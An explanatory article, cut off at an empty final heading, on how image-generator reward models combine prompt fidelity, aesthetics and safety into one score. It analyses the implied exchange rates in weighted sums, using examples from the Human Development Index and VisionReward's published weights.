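# Combining prompt fidelity, aesthetics and safety into one reward for image generators

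## How several judgements of an image become one reward

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most work by diffusion. During training, developers add noise to real images step by step and teach a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the prompt at each stage. This training teaches the network to imitate its training images, not to give people what they want. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual results: wrong object counts and colours, blurry or flawed pictures, and explicit or violent content that can appear even when nobody requested it.

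Developers therefore often add another round of training, in which the generator learns to produce images that score higher. The score usually comes from a reward model, a learned function that takes an image, normally with its prompt, and returns a number. People judge an image on several criteria, but this training uses a single number, so developers combine the criteria into one, called a combined score.

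Three criteria come up most often, and each has its own typical scorer. Prompt fidelity is how closely the image matches the prompt, including the number and position of objects. Aesthetics is how good the image looks, regardless of what it shows. Safety is the absence of content that a stated policy defines as harmful, such as pornography or gore.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore to measure prompt fidelity. The score is the probability that a model trained to answer questions about images answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Until then, the usual measure compared image and prompt using CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP largely ignores word order, so it can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

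The classic aesthetics scorer is older and simpler. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a linear model that uses CLIP's encoding of an image to predict how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Larger networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but the team kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to them. The model doesn't take the prompt as input, so a good photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a bicycle.

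For safety, *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) trains a model that takes an image and a written policy and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the image breaks the policy. The relative likelihood of the two answers gives a probability of violation, and each operator chooses the threshold at which to act. One minus that probability could serve as a safety score in training.

### From choices to a score

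Many reward models learn from comparisons. A rater looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each image a score r, and its training assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, and the full equation is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

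The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 3 from one scorer can't be compared directly with a 3 from another. This makes it awkward to add scores from different scorers.

Raters can also mark each image on its own. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one aesthetic reward model on choices between pairs of images and another on marks from 1 to 5, then used each to post-train Alibaba's image generator. The marks led to better-looking pictures with fewer flaws, and the team adopted them for all its reward models of this type. They attribute this to marks recording how good an image is, whereas a choice records only which of two is better. That is plausible, but the evidence is a side-by-side display of sample images, and the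 two groups of raters also had different instructions.

Developers use a finished score in four main ways:

- In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original generator.
- With a differentiable scorer, developers can send gradients back through the scorer into the generator, which tells them directly how to change its parameters to raise the score.
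- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs, making the better image of each pair more likely and the worse one less so; the pairs can come from human choices or from a scorer's ranking.
- Best-of-n selection leaves the generator alone: it makes n images for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

All four chase the number. Push hard enough and the score can rise while the pictures get worse, which is known as reward hacking.

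### The scorers in common use

Three papers from 2023 set the pattern of training a scorer on people's choices between images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts and trained a reward model on top of BLIP, an image-captioning network. It used the reward model to pick the best of 64 images and to train a diffusion model by gradients. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) built a web app where people generated images from their own prompts and chose between them, then fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million of these choices to produce PickScore. PickScore predicted the users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead hired contractors, gathered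 798,090 choices over images from nine generators and a set of real photographs, and fine-tuned CLIP on them to produce HPSv2.

All of these are still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards that developers train on, and its list still includes ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor. It also includes HPSv3, UnifiedReward and narrower checks such as GenEval, which uses an object detector to verify what is in the picture. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports HPSv3 and a CLIP-based 1–10 aesthetic score for its images.

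Some newer scorers start from a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures and text together and answers in words. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained one, *HPSv3*, on 1.17 million comparisons, and Ban and colleagues trained another on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the output of competing models. Developers of new generators also train their own scorers, one per criterion. Xu and Gao's team has three, for prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four, for alignment, aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness.

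### Where the criteria collapse

Separate criteria can be combined into one reward in three ways. Raters can weigh the criteria themselves and give a single overall judgement, the system can compute a weighted sum of scores from separate scorers, or a model can learn the weights from preferences.

Users of the Pick-a-Pic app combined their judgements themselves, making one overall choice per pair or declaring a tie. The record shows which image won but not whether it won because it matched the prompt or because it was pretty, and no later analysis of that single choice can recover the reason. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that were less faithful to the prompt.

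Other teams told their raters how to make the tradeoff, but their instructions differed. For ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues told raters to put realism and harmlessness above a match with the prompt in most cases, and to prefer the less toxic image even when the other fitted the prompt better. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues told their contractors to choose the more attractive and less distorted image even if the other matched the prompt more closely, and to let the prompt decide mainly when the two looked about equally good. The raters who compared pairs for Qwen-Image-2.0 followed nearly the reverse order. They considered consistency with the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last. Two raters following different teams' instructions correctly could therefore give the same pair opposite labels.

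Training a reward model on human preferences without separating the criteria can make it worse at checking whether an image fits its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that two images for one prompt tend to differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a reward model can predict people's choices well from looks alone. They compared HPSv3 with the vision-language model it started from. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, about ten points more than the original model. But on Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions that arrange the same things differently, HPSv3 scored 66.9%, compared with 83.4% for the original model and 50% for guessing.

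Most of this data contains few judgements about safety. Kirstain and colleagues filtered out prompts with explicit phrases and banned users who generated such content. Wu and colleagues screened their prompts twice. Ma and colleagues asked raters to choose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and did not mention harm. These choices are sensible for a labelling project, but they mean that the resulting scorers learn from few cases in which someone gave up a better picture for a safer one.

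In a **weighted sum**, each criterion has its own scorer, and the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) does this to stop a generator from producing sexual images. Its reward is λ₁ times a safety score plus λ₂ times an alignment score. The safety score comes from an image classifier. The alignment score measures how well the image fits both an automatic caption with the sexual words removed and a fixed phrase about a clothed person, so it does not measure fidelity to what the user typed. Han and Li first rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are bigger.

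Evaluators use weighted sums too. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) grade their generators with WiScore, which gives consistency with the prompt a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetics 0.1. With these weights, a gain of 0.1 in consistency raises the score as much as a gain of 0.7 in aesthetics. WiScore has no safety term, so safety effectively has a weight of zero.

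A weighted sum can also include scores in which raters have already mixed the criteria. Ban and colleagues rescale a preference score, a faithfulness score and a score for respecting constraints, then add them with a weight of 1 each. The preference score comes from voters' overall judgements, so to the extent that they favoured images that matched the prompt, fidelity counts twice and its share of the reward is larger than the weight of 1 on faithfulness suggests.

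**Weights learned from preferences.** The developer can instead let human choices set the weights. The developer scores two images on a list of rules, takes the difference between their scores on each rule, and fits the weights so that the weighted sum of differences predicts which image people picked. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with r written as a weighted sum. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and describes it as logistic regression with an ℓ₁ penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, so the fit also selects which rules to keep.

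Anyone can read the weights, which isn't possible with a single opaque preference score. However, the weights still come from the raters, so they reflect the instructions the raters followed and don't account for kinds of image the raters never compared.

### Four images, one number

In an invented example, a generator makes four images for one prompt, and three scorers rate each one from 0 to 1.

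| Image | Prompt fidelity | Aesthetics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Image A matches the prompt but is ugly, B is beautiful but largely off the prompt, C matches the prompt and looks good but is unsafe, and D is safe but middling in fidelity and aesthetics.

Some images can be compared without weighting the criteria. An image Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. D would dominate a fifth image with scores (0.5, 0.5, 1.0), so nobody who cares about these three criteria would have a reason to choose that image over D. None of the original four images dominates another. A beats D on fidelity but loses on aesthetics, B does the opposite, and C beats D on both but loses on safety. In every other pair, too, each image beats the other on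 at least one criterion. All four are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other available option dominates, and we cannot choose among them by dominance alone.

A weighted sum can. Let the safety weight be s, and split the rest equally, so that fidelity and aesthetics each get (1 − s)/2 and the weights sum to 1. The combined scores are:

- A and B: 1.2 × (1 − s)/2 + 1.0 × s = 0.6 + 0.4s
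- C: 1.7 × (1 − s)/2 + 0.2 × s = 0.85 − 0.65s
- D: 1.1 × (1 − s)/2 + 1.0 × s = 0.55 + 0.45s

C beats A and B when 0.85 − 0.65s is greater than 0.6 + 0.4s, that is, when 1.05s is less than 0.25, or s is below about 0.24. C beats D until s reaches 0.30/1.10, or about 0.27, so the comparison with A and B sets the limit on s.

| Safety weight s | A and B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.785 | 0.595 | C |
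| 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.640 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.663 | A and B |
| 1/3 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.700 | A and B |

Best-of-four selection still returns the unsafe image when safety has a fifth of the total weight. D never has the highest score alone, because A scores 0.05 × (1 − s) higher, where s is safety's share of the weight. When safety has all the weight, A, B and D tie.

With equal weights, A and B tie, and a rater's choice between them depends on the instructions. Under the HPSv2 instructions a rater would pick B, the better-looking image, and under the Qwen order of priorities a rater would pick A. A rater's choices also indicate the weights behind them. If a rater weighs fidelity and aesthetics equally, adds up the criteria in this way and prefers C to A, the rater's safety weight must be below 0.24. A reward model that fits such choices will learn a weight in that range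 without anyone having set it.

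## What the weights in a combined score mean

In the four-image example, the unsafe image C won until safety had about 24% of the weight. The weights determine how much gain on the other criteria makes up for losing one unit of safety. Compared with A, image C has 0.8 less safety, 0.05 less fidelity and 0.55 more aesthetics, so its net gain on fidelity and aesthetics is 0.5. C therefore wins as long as one unit of safety is worth less than 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, units of the others. At a safety weight of 0.238, it is worth exactly 0.625.

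Every weighted sum fixes prices like this. Write the combined score as

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an image's score on one criterion and each w is the weight on that criterion. If the image loses one unit on criterion i, S falls by wᵢ. Each unit the image gains on another criterion j adds wⱼ. To bring S back to where it was, the image therefore needs to gain

wᵢ / wⱼ

units of j. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two criteria, and economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. In WiScore, for example, one unit of consistency is worth 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, units of realism.

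For other formulas, the same reasoning applies to very small changes in the scores. The exchange rate is how fast S rises with criterion i, divided by how fast it rises with criterion j. In a weighted sum, these two slopes are the weights, so the exchange rate is the same for every image, whatever its scores.

### Why a weight doesn't measure importance

People who build indices usually choose weights by asking which component matters most. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, quote OECD advice to do this and argue that it rests on a mistake found in most indices. On their account, importance is a property of the component itself, so whether wildlife matters more than income doesn't depend on whether a statistician counts income in euros or in thousands of euros, although the weight in a weighted sum does depend on the unit.

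Their example is a sustainability index made from GDP and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose its makers decide that €100 million of extra GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If they measure GDP in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. In a country of a million people, €100 million is €100 per person, so if they measure GDP per head, the ratio has to be 100, even though the trade-off is the same.

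Putting everything on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. Munda and Nardo express each country's figure as a percentage of the leading country's. In their made-up data, the largest economy has a GDP of €100 billion, so €100 million is 0.1% of it. The highest GDP per head is €32,000, so €100 is about 0.3% of it. The same judgement about wildlife therefore needs weights that differ threefold, depending on whether the score uses total GDP or GDP per head.

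The same error is easy to make with image scorers. A developer who gives equal weights to the LAION aesthetic score, which is out of 10, and a safety score between 0 and 1 makes one aesthetic point count as much as the difference between a certainly harmful image and a certainly harmless one. Few people would openly endorse that trade-off, but calling the weights "equal" makes it sound neutral.

Weights can measure importance under a different rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares two images one criterion at a time and gives each criterion's full weight to the image that scores better on it, however narrow the lead. With equal weights, A beats C by two thirds to one third, because A is ahead on safety and, by 0.05, on fidelity. The result no longer depends on the units, but it also ignores the size of every difference, a drawback Munda and Nardo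 accept.

For developers who want a weighted sum, Munda and Nardo recommend deriving the weights from judgements of indifference. Suppose a rater can't choose between an image with fidelity 0.8 and aesthetics 0.4 and another with fidelity 0.7 and aesthetics 0.7. For the two totals to be equal, 0.1 of fidelity must add as much as 0.3 of aesthetics, so the fidelity weight is three times the aesthetics weight. With n criteria, n − 1 such judgements and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 determine all the weights. The method is laborious, and it assumes that the scores are exact, which scores from learned models aren't.

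### Weights and ranges

Decision analysts reached a similar conclusion by considering the range of each criterion. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote a question from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. If an option were at its worst level on every criterion and you could move some of them to their best level, which would you choose? The relative value of those moves gives the swing weights. A very important criterion that hardly varies among the available options should get a small weight, because there is little to gain by moving it.

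In symbols, let Rᵢ be the range of criterion i, its best level minus its worst, and let Wᵢ be the weight on that criterion after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. One original unit of i is then worth

(Wᵢ / Rᵢ) ÷ (Wⱼ / Rⱼ)

original units of j. If the range changes and the weight doesn't, the exchange rate moves.

Rescaling scores by their observed range can go badly wrong with safety. Suppose a generator's images score between 0.9 and 1.0 on safety and between 0.3 and 0.9 on fidelity, and the developer rescales both to 0–1 and weights them equally. A change of 0.1 in the original safety score now counts as much as a change of 0.6 in fidelity, so one unit of safety is worth 6 units of fidelity. Then an image from a new batch of prompts scores 0.2 on safety, and the developer refits the safety range to run from 0.2 to 1.0. One unit of safety is now worth 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, units of fidelity.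 The weights are still equal, but safety counts for one eighth as much relative to fidelity as it did before the harmful image turned up.

People don't naturally adjust their weights for the range of each attribute. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of eliciting weights. When participants rated importance directly, their weights didn't change with the range at all. Weights from swing questions and tradeoff questions did change, but less than the theory requires. Tradeoff questions also put more weight on the most important attribute than swing questions did. Parnell and Trainor, who taught swing weighting to cadets and engineers, found that students say they understand it and then go back to rating importance. Determining the values takes effort even for specialists. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes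 in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve errors that people frequently make when they state how much of one objective should compensate for less of another.

Rating instructions for image datasets mostly state which criteria matter more. ImageReward, for example, told raters to put harmlessness above a match with the prompt "in most cases", which left each rater to decide how much harm outweighs how much mismatch.

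### How much a component really moves the score

The weights in a combined score set how much one unit of prompt fidelity, aesthetics or safety is worth relative to the others. The size of the gap between two images' scores, which the weights don't show, often decides which image wins.

Suppose a fidelity scorer and an aesthetics scorer each get a weight of one half. Across a generator's images, fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and aesthetics scores one of 0.5, fifty times as large, and the two are uncorrelated. The exchange rate is exactly 1. But the variance of the combined score is

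0.5² × 0.01² + 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.000025 + 0.0625,

and fidelity contributes one part in 2,501 of it, or 0.04%. An image that is two standard deviations better on fidelity gains 0.02 on that scorer. It still loses to a rival that is a tenth of a standard deviation prettier, because that is worth 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution and we draw two images at random, the one with the higher combined score is the prettier one 99.4% of the time and the more faithful one 50.6% of the time. In practice the developer has trained on aesthetics alone.

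To give both scorers the same influence, the developer would have to make the fidelity weight fifty times the aesthetics weight (about 0.98 and 0.02), or divide each score by its standard deviation before combining them. *Measuring What Matters* (Wydick, 2026), a guide to building indices for economists, warns that items with more variance dominate a plain sum whatever they measure, and describes standardising as the usual solution.

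A component's influence also depends on how it correlates with the other components. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) measures influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were held fixed. The paper applies this measure to two university rankings from 2008. In the Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, the opinion of recruiters had a nominal weight of 10% but an influence of 24%, after rescaling the influences to sum to 100%. The staff-to-student ratio had a weight of 20% and an influence of 9%. The Shanghai ranking's six indicators had weights of 10% or 20%, but they were so closely correlated that their influences all fell between 15% and 19%.

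| Indicator, Times Higher Education Supplement 2008 | Nominal weight | Real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 40% | 36% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 17% |
| Recruiter review | 10% | 24% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 9% |

This measure can overstate a component's influence when that component is positively correlated with another. In the fiftyfold example, if fidelity and aesthetics had a correlation of 0.5, holding fidelity fixed would remove about 26% of the variance in the combined score, up from 0.04%, even though fidelity itself would still add almost nothing. Faithful images would score higher mainly because they tended to be more attractive. A developer who saw the 26% might conclude that the reward was promoting fidelity, and discover the mistake only when training produced attractive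 images that didn't match the prompt.

Equal influence is not always the right aim, either. Wydick discusses the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that screens for depression by adding up raw answers. One item asks about suicidal thoughts, which are rare but grave, and rescaling every item by its spread could distort how much that item counts. Safety scores have a similar problem. If nearly all of a generator's images are harmless, the safety score has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes tiny differences between harmless images look large. The developer still has to decide how much a unit of each score should count, because that can't be calculated from the sample.

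### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known case of a combined score with an exchange rate that nobody had stated. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head, and the UNDP rescales each between a fixed floor and ceiling. For income it uses the logarithm, so that an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of the three rescaled figures. That year the UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

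Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what the new formula implied for the tradeoff between income and length of life. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, give the floors, 20 years for life expectancy and $163 for annual income, and with these anyone can repeat the calculation. An extra year of life raises the index by a fraction 1/(3(L − 20)), where L is life expectancy. An extra dollar raises it by a fraction 1/(3y ln(y/163)), where y is income per head. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year of life in dollars:

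y × ln(y/163) / (L − 20).

Zimbabwe's income was $176 per head, barely above the minimum in the Human Development Index formula, and its life expectancy was about 47. At those levels, the formula values an extra year of life expectancy at 50 cents of annual income per head. Ravallion's figure is $0.51, and his next lowest is $5.51, for Liberia. In the richest countries the value reaches about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have counted as progress in human development.

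Some of this gap would have existed without the geometric mean. If the UNDP had kept the ordinary average with the new floors and ceilings, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of annual income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The richest country's income was 460 times Zimbabwe's, so the value of a year would have varied 460-fold, compared with more than 17,000-fold under the geometric mean. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The new value equals the old one multiplied by the country's rescaled income and divided by its rescaled life expectancy, so it falls wherever rescaled income is lower than rescaled life expectancy.

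The choice of floor also matters a great deal, though it looks like a minor detail. Setting it at $100 instead of $163 would have raised the value of a Zimbabwean year of life about sevenfold, from 50 cents to about $3.70.

Francisco Rodríguez, who led research for the UNDP report, rejected this reading of the index. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (Rodríguez, 2010), he replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. He said it isn't a utility function or a social welfare function, and societies may value other things as well. A longer version of the reply, *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (Rodriguez, 2011), defends the pattern of tradeoffs itself. Once people have food, shelter and clothing, more money adds little to their capabilities, so it takes far more dollars to match a year of life in a rich country than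 in a poor one. Ravallion reports a related argument from three members of the report's team, Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi. They argue that no government is likely to treat the HDI as the only thing to maximise, so its tradeoffs don't express "values".

Ravallion had two answers. First, the index implies exchange rates between its components however it is used. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011), he calls them the valuations implicit in the index "and no more than that". If a measure of wellbeing values a year of life at 50 cents, readers have good reason to doubt the measure. Second, he argued in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) that the UNDP was being inconsistent. It had changed the formula because the old one let the components substitute for each other too freely, which is itself a complaint about tradeoffs.

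Ravallion is right that the exchange rates exist and that the UNDP should have published them. The defence of the pattern is stronger than he allows, since a dollar is worth more to someone living on $176 a year. But the logarithm had already accounted for that, and it produced the 460-fold gap. Multiplying the components together widened the gap a further 37-fold, which Rodríguez's point about the declining usefulness of money doesn't explain. Anand (2018) argues in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that it is ethically wrong to count an extra year of life for less because the person living it is poor or unschooled, and recommends going back to the ordinary average.

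### When the score is there to be maximised

A reward is meant to be maximised, so someone who trains an image generator can't reply, as a defender of the HDI might, that nobody means to maximise the index. Ravallion notes in passing that when people do want to maximise a measure, its valuations have "powerful further implications". He gives the case of a policymaker with a fixed budget, who should keep moving money between two components until their exchange rate in the index equals the ratio of the costs of an extra unit of each.

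The weights in a combined score affect how a generator trained on it trades one quality for another. Suppose the best the generator can achieve is any combination of fidelity f and aesthetics a for which f² + a² = 1, so improving one lowers the other. The combined score is highest where f/a equals the ratio of the two weights. With equal weights, the generator ends up at 0.71 on both. With weights of 7 to 1, the ratio of consistency to aesthetics in WiScore, it ends up at 0.99 on fidelity and 0.14 on aesthetics. An evaluator using a 7-to-1 score can still look at the images and object that they're ugly, but a generator trained on that score will produce ugly images unless something else in training prevents it.

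A developer can reasonably adjust the weights until the pictures look right, so the weights needn't directly express anyone's values. Whoever judges the pictures still decides how much of one quality to give up for another, but without writing that down. Stopping training early or penalising drift from the original generator also helps, because it keeps the generator from fully maximising the combined score, though each training step still moves in a direction that depends on the weights.

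An index can become a target even if nobody designed it as one. Ravallion describes a cabinet minister whose president had ordered him to quickly improve the country's poor place in the World Bank's ranking for ease of doing business. The minister found the key indicators, passed a few simple laws, and markedly improved the ranking. He readily admitted that the change would probably make no significant difference to the country's development.

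### Rankings that turn on the weights

Two versions of an index can be highly correlated and still rank some countries very differently. Makers of indices often cite such a correlation to show that other weights would give nearly the same results. When Ravallion compared the 2010 HDI with an alternative that combines the same components by a different formula, the correlation was 0.98, but New Zealand fell from third place to eighteenth and Qatar rose from thirty-eighth to third.

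Small differences in a score matter more when an outcome depends steeply on it. The World Bank grades the policies and institutions of poor countries and divides up its cheap loans using an index of those grades that puts a weight of 0.68 on governance. Ravallion found a correlation of 0.96 between this index and one that weights the four groups of grades equally. But the allocation per person rises with roughly the fifth power of the index, so a country that scores 4% higher gets about 22% more. Of the 77 countries that receive these loans, 16 gained at least 20% from the heavier weight on governance and 15 lost at least 20%. Best-of-n selection is steeper still because it keeps only the top-scoring image, so two rewards can agree on almost all of a generator's images and still select different ones.

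Uncertainty in the data adds to this. Ravallion cites a study by Høyland, Moene and Willumsen that estimated the uncertainty in each country's position in the doing-business ranking. Georgia ranked 18th, with a 95% interval from 11th to 59th, and Mauritius ranked 27th, with an interval from 16th to 77th. The best countries were easy to distinguish from the worst, but most of those in the middle were hard to distinguish from one another.

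The same thing happens with image generators. Hong and colleagues trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with several combinations of rewards and graded the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. In their labels, HPS is a preference scorer, GDino is an object detector, ORM is a model that checks the image against the prompt, and T2I-R1 is an earlier recipe that mixes several rewards. ArtifactReward, their own scorer, penalises visual flaws. The last column below uses equal weights instead of the WiScore weights.

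| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | WiScore | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-R1 + ArtifactReward | 0.3435 | 0.5580 | 0.5195 | 0.4040 | 0.4737 |
| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.4009 | 0.4770 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5600 | 0.5095 | 0.3964 | 0.4677 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3799 | 0.4743 |
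| No extra training | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 | 0.3253 |

T2I-R1 with ArtifactReward ranks first by WiScore, 0.003 ahead of HPS and GDino with ArtifactReward, but falls 0.003 behind it when consistency, realism and aesthetics are weighted equally. The order depends on the weight given to consistency, because T2I-R1 with ArtifactReward leads by 0.0100 on consistency but trails by 0.0185 on realism and 0.0015 on aesthetics. If realism keeps twice the weight of aesthetics, T2I-R1 with ArtifactReward leads only when consistency has more than about 56% of the total weight. The rank of HPS with ArtifactReward changes more, from sixth of the eleven versions in the full results by WiScore to second with equal weights.

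Other parts of the ranking don't depend on the weights. The combination of HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward matches ORM with ArtifactReward on consistency and beats it on realism and aesthetics, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. The untrained generator is last on all three criteria, so it comes last under any positive weights. Hong and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and the 0.003 gap between the top two might not reappear in a second run, even with the same weights.

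### A dashboard or a single index

Because the weights are so contestable, an alternative to adding the figures up is a dashboard, which shows each one separately. Ravallion leans towards dashboards for most practical uses, because people can act on the individual components. He imagines a government that can give each district either cash or better public services. Some districts are poor but well served, and others are better off but badly served. A combined poverty index could give both kinds the same score, and a government that relied on it would send some of them the wrong help. Images A and B from the four-image example also tie under equal weights, and their shared score doesn't show that A needs better looks and B needs better fidelity.

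An index can still be useful. Ravallion credits the Human Development Index with drawing attention to parts of welfare that market incomes miss, and a single ranking is easy for politicians and journalists to follow. Averaging can also cancel out errors when several indicators measure the same thing. This is a decent reason to combine three scorers of prompt fidelity into one score, but not to add fidelity to safety, because they are different quantities.

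A dashboard also doesn't settle how to trade one criterion against another. If each of two generators is better on some criterion, a developer who must release one of them has to accept less of something, and the choice implies limits on the exchange rate between criteria even if nobody calculates them. For comparing finished generators, the sensible course is to publish the separate figures along with the total and let readers apply their own weights, as the OECD's Better Life Index website does for countries. This adds one column per criterion to the results table. Hong and colleagues published their separate figures, so anyone can check what happens to their ranking under different weights.

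## The exchange rates inside learned image rewards

Most learned image rewards are a single large network that returns one number, and nobody can read the exchange rate between two criteria off its parameters. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It publishes the weight on every item in its score, so anyone can calculate how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another.

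VisionReward uses a checklist of about 60 yes/no questions about an image, such as whether the main subject is prominent or the colours are bright. CogVLM2, a vision-language model trained on annotators' answers to the same questions about 48,000 images, answers them. Many of the questions mark steps on a scale. For safety, annotators rated each image on five levels from "safe" to "very harmful", and four questions mark the steps between them, so a safe image gets four yeses and a very harmful one gets none. Prompt fidelity is a single item, which VisionReward scores with VQAScore.

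The total is a weighted sum of the answers, counting 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The team fitted the weights by logistic regression on 44,000 pairs of images that people had already chosen between. Of these pairs, 24,000 came from HPDv2 (the dataset behind HPSv2) and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB (the dataset behind ImageReward). As in AutoRubric-T2I, the regression uses the differences between the two images' answers. After each pass through the data, the procedure sets any negative weights to zero, and it repeats until the weights settle. Of the 60 questions in the published tables, 28 end up with a positive weight and 27 with zero. The other five only check whether there is something to judge, such as a hand or a face, and have no weight.

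### The price of safety

The table shows some of the weights, along with the correlation between each answer and people's preferences.

| Question answered "yes" | Weight | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Shows what the prompt describes | 2.354 | 0.297 |
| Not empty | 0.583 | 0.205 |
| Not monotonous | 0.211 | 0.271 |
| Bright colours | 0.076 | 0.098 |
| Perfect hands | 0.072 | −0.015 |
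| Evokes a very positive emotion | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Avoids serious harmfulness | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| Avoids obvious harmfulness | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| Harmless | 0.000 | 0.106 |
| Completely safe | 0.000 | 0.118 |

Going from seriously harmful to completely safe adds 0.012 + 0.015, or 0.027, to the reward. Bright colours add 0.076, nearly three times as much, so a seriously harmful image in bright colours scores higher than a completely safe one in ordinary colours if all the other answers are the same. A full match with the prompt adds 2.354, 87 times the whole safety range. If VQAScore enters the sum as a number between 0 and 1, raising it by 0.027/2.354, or about 0.011, offsets the drop from completely safe to seriously harmful.

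The Bradley–Terry formula turns these differences into predicted choices. If two images differ only in that one is completely safe and the other very harmful, it predicts that people will pick the safe one 50.7% of the time. The figure is 51.9% for bright colours and 91.3% for a full match with the prompt against no match.

The upper half of the safety scale adds nothing to the reward. "Harmless" and "completely safe" both have zero weight, so an image that annotators would call "potentially harmful" scores as high as one they would call "safe".

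CogVLM2, the model underlying VisionReward, can recognise much of the harm, but the weighted sum gives its safety answers almost no weight. In the team's own test, VisionReward answered 83.9% of safety questions correctly, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for Gemini.

Xu, Huang and colleagues used VisionReward to train the image generator SDXL on pairs in which one image was at least as good as the other on every dimension. They report that its safety score improved from −0.008 to −0.001. However, the safety dimension also includes emotion, and the question about very positive emotion has nearly twice the weight of the four safety questions together, so more cheerful pictures could account for the whole gain.

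In the video version, all four safety questions have a weight of zero, so harm does not directly change the score. Having letters in the video adds 0.145 to it.

### How safety can lose its weight

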